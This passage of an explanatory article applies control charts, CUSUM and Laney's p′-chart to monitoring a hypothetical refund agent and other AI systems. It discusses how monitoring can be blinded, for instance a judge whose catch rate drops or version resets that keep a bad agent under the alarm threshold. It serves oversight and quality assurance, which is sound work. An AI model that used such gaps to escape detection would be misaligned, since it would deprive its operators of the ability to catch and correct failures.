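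Charts of the agent's behaviour might have been more sensitive. Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, analysed 234,760 tool calls from her own logs and found that Claude had gone from reading code before editing it to editing straight away. An agent makes many tool calls per task, so such a shift shows up much sooner than a change in the pass rate. The refund agent averages 18 lookups per case. If the standard deviation between cases is four, the three-sigma limits for a day's average are only about 0.3 lookups either side of 18. But a change in behaviour may be harmless, so an alarm on this chart would be a reason to audit more refunds and would not count as a failure.

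A chart is also a slow way to judge a deliberate change. The company can instead run the old and new versions side by side on the same cases. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

### Charts for rare failures

The p-chart works badly for the refund agent because its failures are so rare. On a chart of each day's 1,370 refunds, two wrong refunds in a day would exceed the upper limit, which would happen by chance about three times a year. The lower limit would be negative, so the chart could never show an improvement. A monthly chart would signal at 11 wrong refunds, compared with an average of about four. If the failure rate doubled, the chart would have only a 22% chance of signalling in any month.

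For rare failures, charting the number of refunds between failures makes more sense. At the target rate, that number averages 10,000, and there is a 5% chance that the next failure will come within 513 refunds, or about nine hours' work. The retailer could investigate whenever two failures come that close together.

This rule ignores everything before the last two failures. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total instead. To distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 5,000, the retailer would update the total after each refund:

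after a wrong refund: new total = old total + 1

after a correct refund: new total = old total − 1/6,931, but never below 0

The steps come from Wald's sequential test, rescaled so that a failure adds 1. The main difference from Wald's test is that the total can't fall below zero. Without this floor, a year of good work could push the total so low that months of bad work wouldn't trigger the alarm. If the retailer sets the alarm at 3, it will usually take at least four wrong refunds in fairly quick succession to trigger it.

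The table gives the average time from the start of monitoring to the first alarm, assuming that the retailer finds every wrong refund at once:

| True failure rate | Two failures within 513 refunds | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (false alarm) | 153 days | 162 days |
| 1 in 5,000 | 41 days | 27 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 days | 2.9 days |

The CUSUM detects the doubling sooner, even though it raises slightly fewer false alarms, but the simpler rule detects a tenfold rise a little faster. Zwetsloot and colleagues find the same pattern for control charts in general and recommend using a CUSUM or a similar chart alongside a Shewhart chart.

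During the 27-day delay, the agent would make only about seven wrong refunds, compared with four at the target rate. The delay costs the retailer about $740.

### Auditing one refund in twenty

Suppose the retailer has no automated judge and its staff audit a random 5% of refunds, or about 68 a day. At the target rate, the agent issues about one wrong refund a week, so the audit will find one about every 20 weeks on average.

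All the times in the table then become 20 times as long. The CUSUM would take about 18 months to detect a doubling of the failure rate, by which time the agent would have made roughly 150 wrong refunds. If the rate rose tenfold, detection would take two months, and the agent would make about 80 wrong refunds, costing $16,000. False alarms would occur only once every nine years, so the retailer could lower the threshold from 3 to 2. The CUSUM would then detect a doubling in about 11 months, with a false alarm every three and a half years.

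So a small random audit can't protect the retailer from a moderate deterioration. Auditing more refunds would help, but at $1 each even the 5% audit costs $25,000 a year, more than twice the losses the managers were willing to accept.

The judge that flags about seven refunds a day for people to check is a better source for the chart. It catches 90% of wrong refunds, so the CUSUM would detect a doubling of the error rate in about 30 days. But if an update lowered the judge's catch rate to 45%, the agent would appear to have improved. The retailer can check for such changes in the judge by regularly planting known errors.

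### Baselines that expire

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for wider use of these methods and describes trustworthy deployment as "a problem of statistical process control". Xie proposes that companies reduce each interaction to a score, such as whether a user had to correct the answer, and sound an alarm when the scores change persistently. Because users adapt to earlier answers and models change, Xie argues that the methods have to allow for dependence between results. The article is a discussion and reports no experiments.

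One experiment suggests that this adaptation is necessary. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer to detect when a model starts making things up. A conventional version, which assumed that the measurements followed bell curves, took 41 tokens to raise the alarm, while a simple detector that evaluated each token separately took 31. A version that learned its scores from data took 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the cases it detected.

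The refund agent's wrong payments are easier to count than hallucinated tokens, but its baseline is harder to establish. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown sets a new baseline for each model, using the median pass rate from its first 14 days. The baseline was about 54% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. Brown sells access to competing models, so has an interest in showing that models drift, but separate baselines are sensible because Opus 4.7 could have lost 11 points against the Opus 4.6 baseline without appearing worse than normal.

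A new baseline can also include a fault. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April with the instruction to keep messages short. A baseline set from the model's first four days would have reflected the faulty product, and the repair on 20 April would have looked like an unexplained improvement.

Companies don't always know when they need a new baseline. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and its probability, and checking a service every hour cost about 14 cents a year. The checks found that undisclosed changes were widespread. Such a check can show the retailer that its model has changed, but not whether the model has got worse. It would have missed the three changes to Claude Code, because Anthropic made them in the product and not in the API.

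Updating the limits continuously avoids choosing a date, but it can miss an agent that turns bad slowly. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports this result in simulations of agents that learn from one another. Moving limits failed to catch the slow change, while fixed limits raised false alarms as the agents learned.

The refund agent makes only about four wrong refunds a month, so a version that lasts a month provides too few failures to estimate a new baseline. The retailer can instead set the control limits from the target rate, as the CUSUM above does. The University of Minnesota Morris' software offers the same option for p-charts, called "control to standard".

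A chart based on the target can run across many versions. The retailer shouldn't reset the total at each release, because developers who released a new version every week could then keep a bad agent below the threshold almost indefinitely. But the chart won't reveal a decline that stays within the target. If an agent's failure rate rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000, it would fail five times as often but raise few alarms.

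### More variation than chance allows

The p-chart's formula assumes that every trial in every batch has the same chance of failure. Suppose the refund agent hands 5% of its cases to staff, and the formula puts the limits for the daily share at 3.2% and 6.8%. But customers bring different problems on Mondays and Saturdays, so the true share also changes from day to day. If it typically varies by one percentage point, the observed share will fall outside the limits on about 46 days a year, and people would soon stop investigating those days.

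David Laney's p′-chart, which he published in 2002, widens the limits to match the variation in the data. The retailer first converts each day's share into a number of standard errors from the average, *z*. It then takes the average difference between one day's *z* and the next, and divides it by 1.128, which gives a factor of about 1 if the formula's assumption holds:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × factor

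In this example the factor is about 2, so the limits become roughly 1.5% and 8.5%, and false alarms fall to about one a year. The chart is also less sensitive, since the agent can now hand over 8% of its cases without raising an alarm.

Laney's correction treats all the extra variation as ordinary, which may be wrong. If the agent does worse every afternoon because the payment service is overloaded, the retailer should fix the service rather than widen the limits. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise looking for such patterns while setting up the chart. Separate charts for weekdays and weekends might remove most of the extra variation without any correction.

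The variation can also be smaller than the formula assumes, particularly if testers run the same tasks every day. An agent that always passes 29 tasks and always fails 21 will score 58% every time. The website all-the-noises, which covers noise in benchmarks, lists standard errors of about 5.4 points for leading coding agents, of which rerunning the same tasks appears to account for only 1.7 to 2.7. If Marginlab's tasks are the same every day and behave similarly, its daily three-sigma limits should be 7 to 10 points either side of the baseline instead of 21. It could then detect a fall from 58% to 54% in two to six days. In that case, the critics of its sample size would have been too harsh, and noise would be a less likely explanation for its "Nominal" status in April than a set of tasks that didn't include the situations in which users were having trouble.

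### Many charts at once

A company will probably keep several charts. If the retailer tracks 40 measures every day, such as wrong refusals, tool errors and refunds for each type of product, each chart with three-sigma limits will raise a false alarm about once a year, and the 40 together will raise one about every nine days. Widening the limits to four sigma brings the total back to about one a year but makes every chart less sensitive. Three-sigma limits would have produced about 12 false alarms a day across the 189 services checked hourly, which helps explain why the researchers reported a change only at 12 standard deviations or more.

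Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend ranking the signals so that staff deal with the critical ones first, and deciding in advance how to respond to each. For the refund agent, after an alarm on the chart of wrong refunds, all large refunds could go to staff until someone found the cause. An alarm on lookups per case might lead only to 200 extra audits.

### Stable and still unacceptable

The login agent in the first example failed at a steady rate of 38%, so it was in control in Shewhart's sense. A chart with limits based on the agent's own past would have raised no alarm while that rate held. Basing the limits on a target failure rate avoids this problem.

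Shewhart's approach fits agents least well in its advice not to investigate individual failures while the failure count is normal. In a factory, a slightly short axle may have no particular cause, and an engineer who looks for one will waste time. But an agent tends to fail on the same cases every time, so a single wrong refund can lead the retailer to a clause that the agent always misreads, even if the week's count is normal.

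Deming's warning applies to rewording the instructions for the retailer's agent because of one refund. A change that corrects one clause may cause errors in another, so developers should first rerun that case and a few hundred others with the old and new wording.
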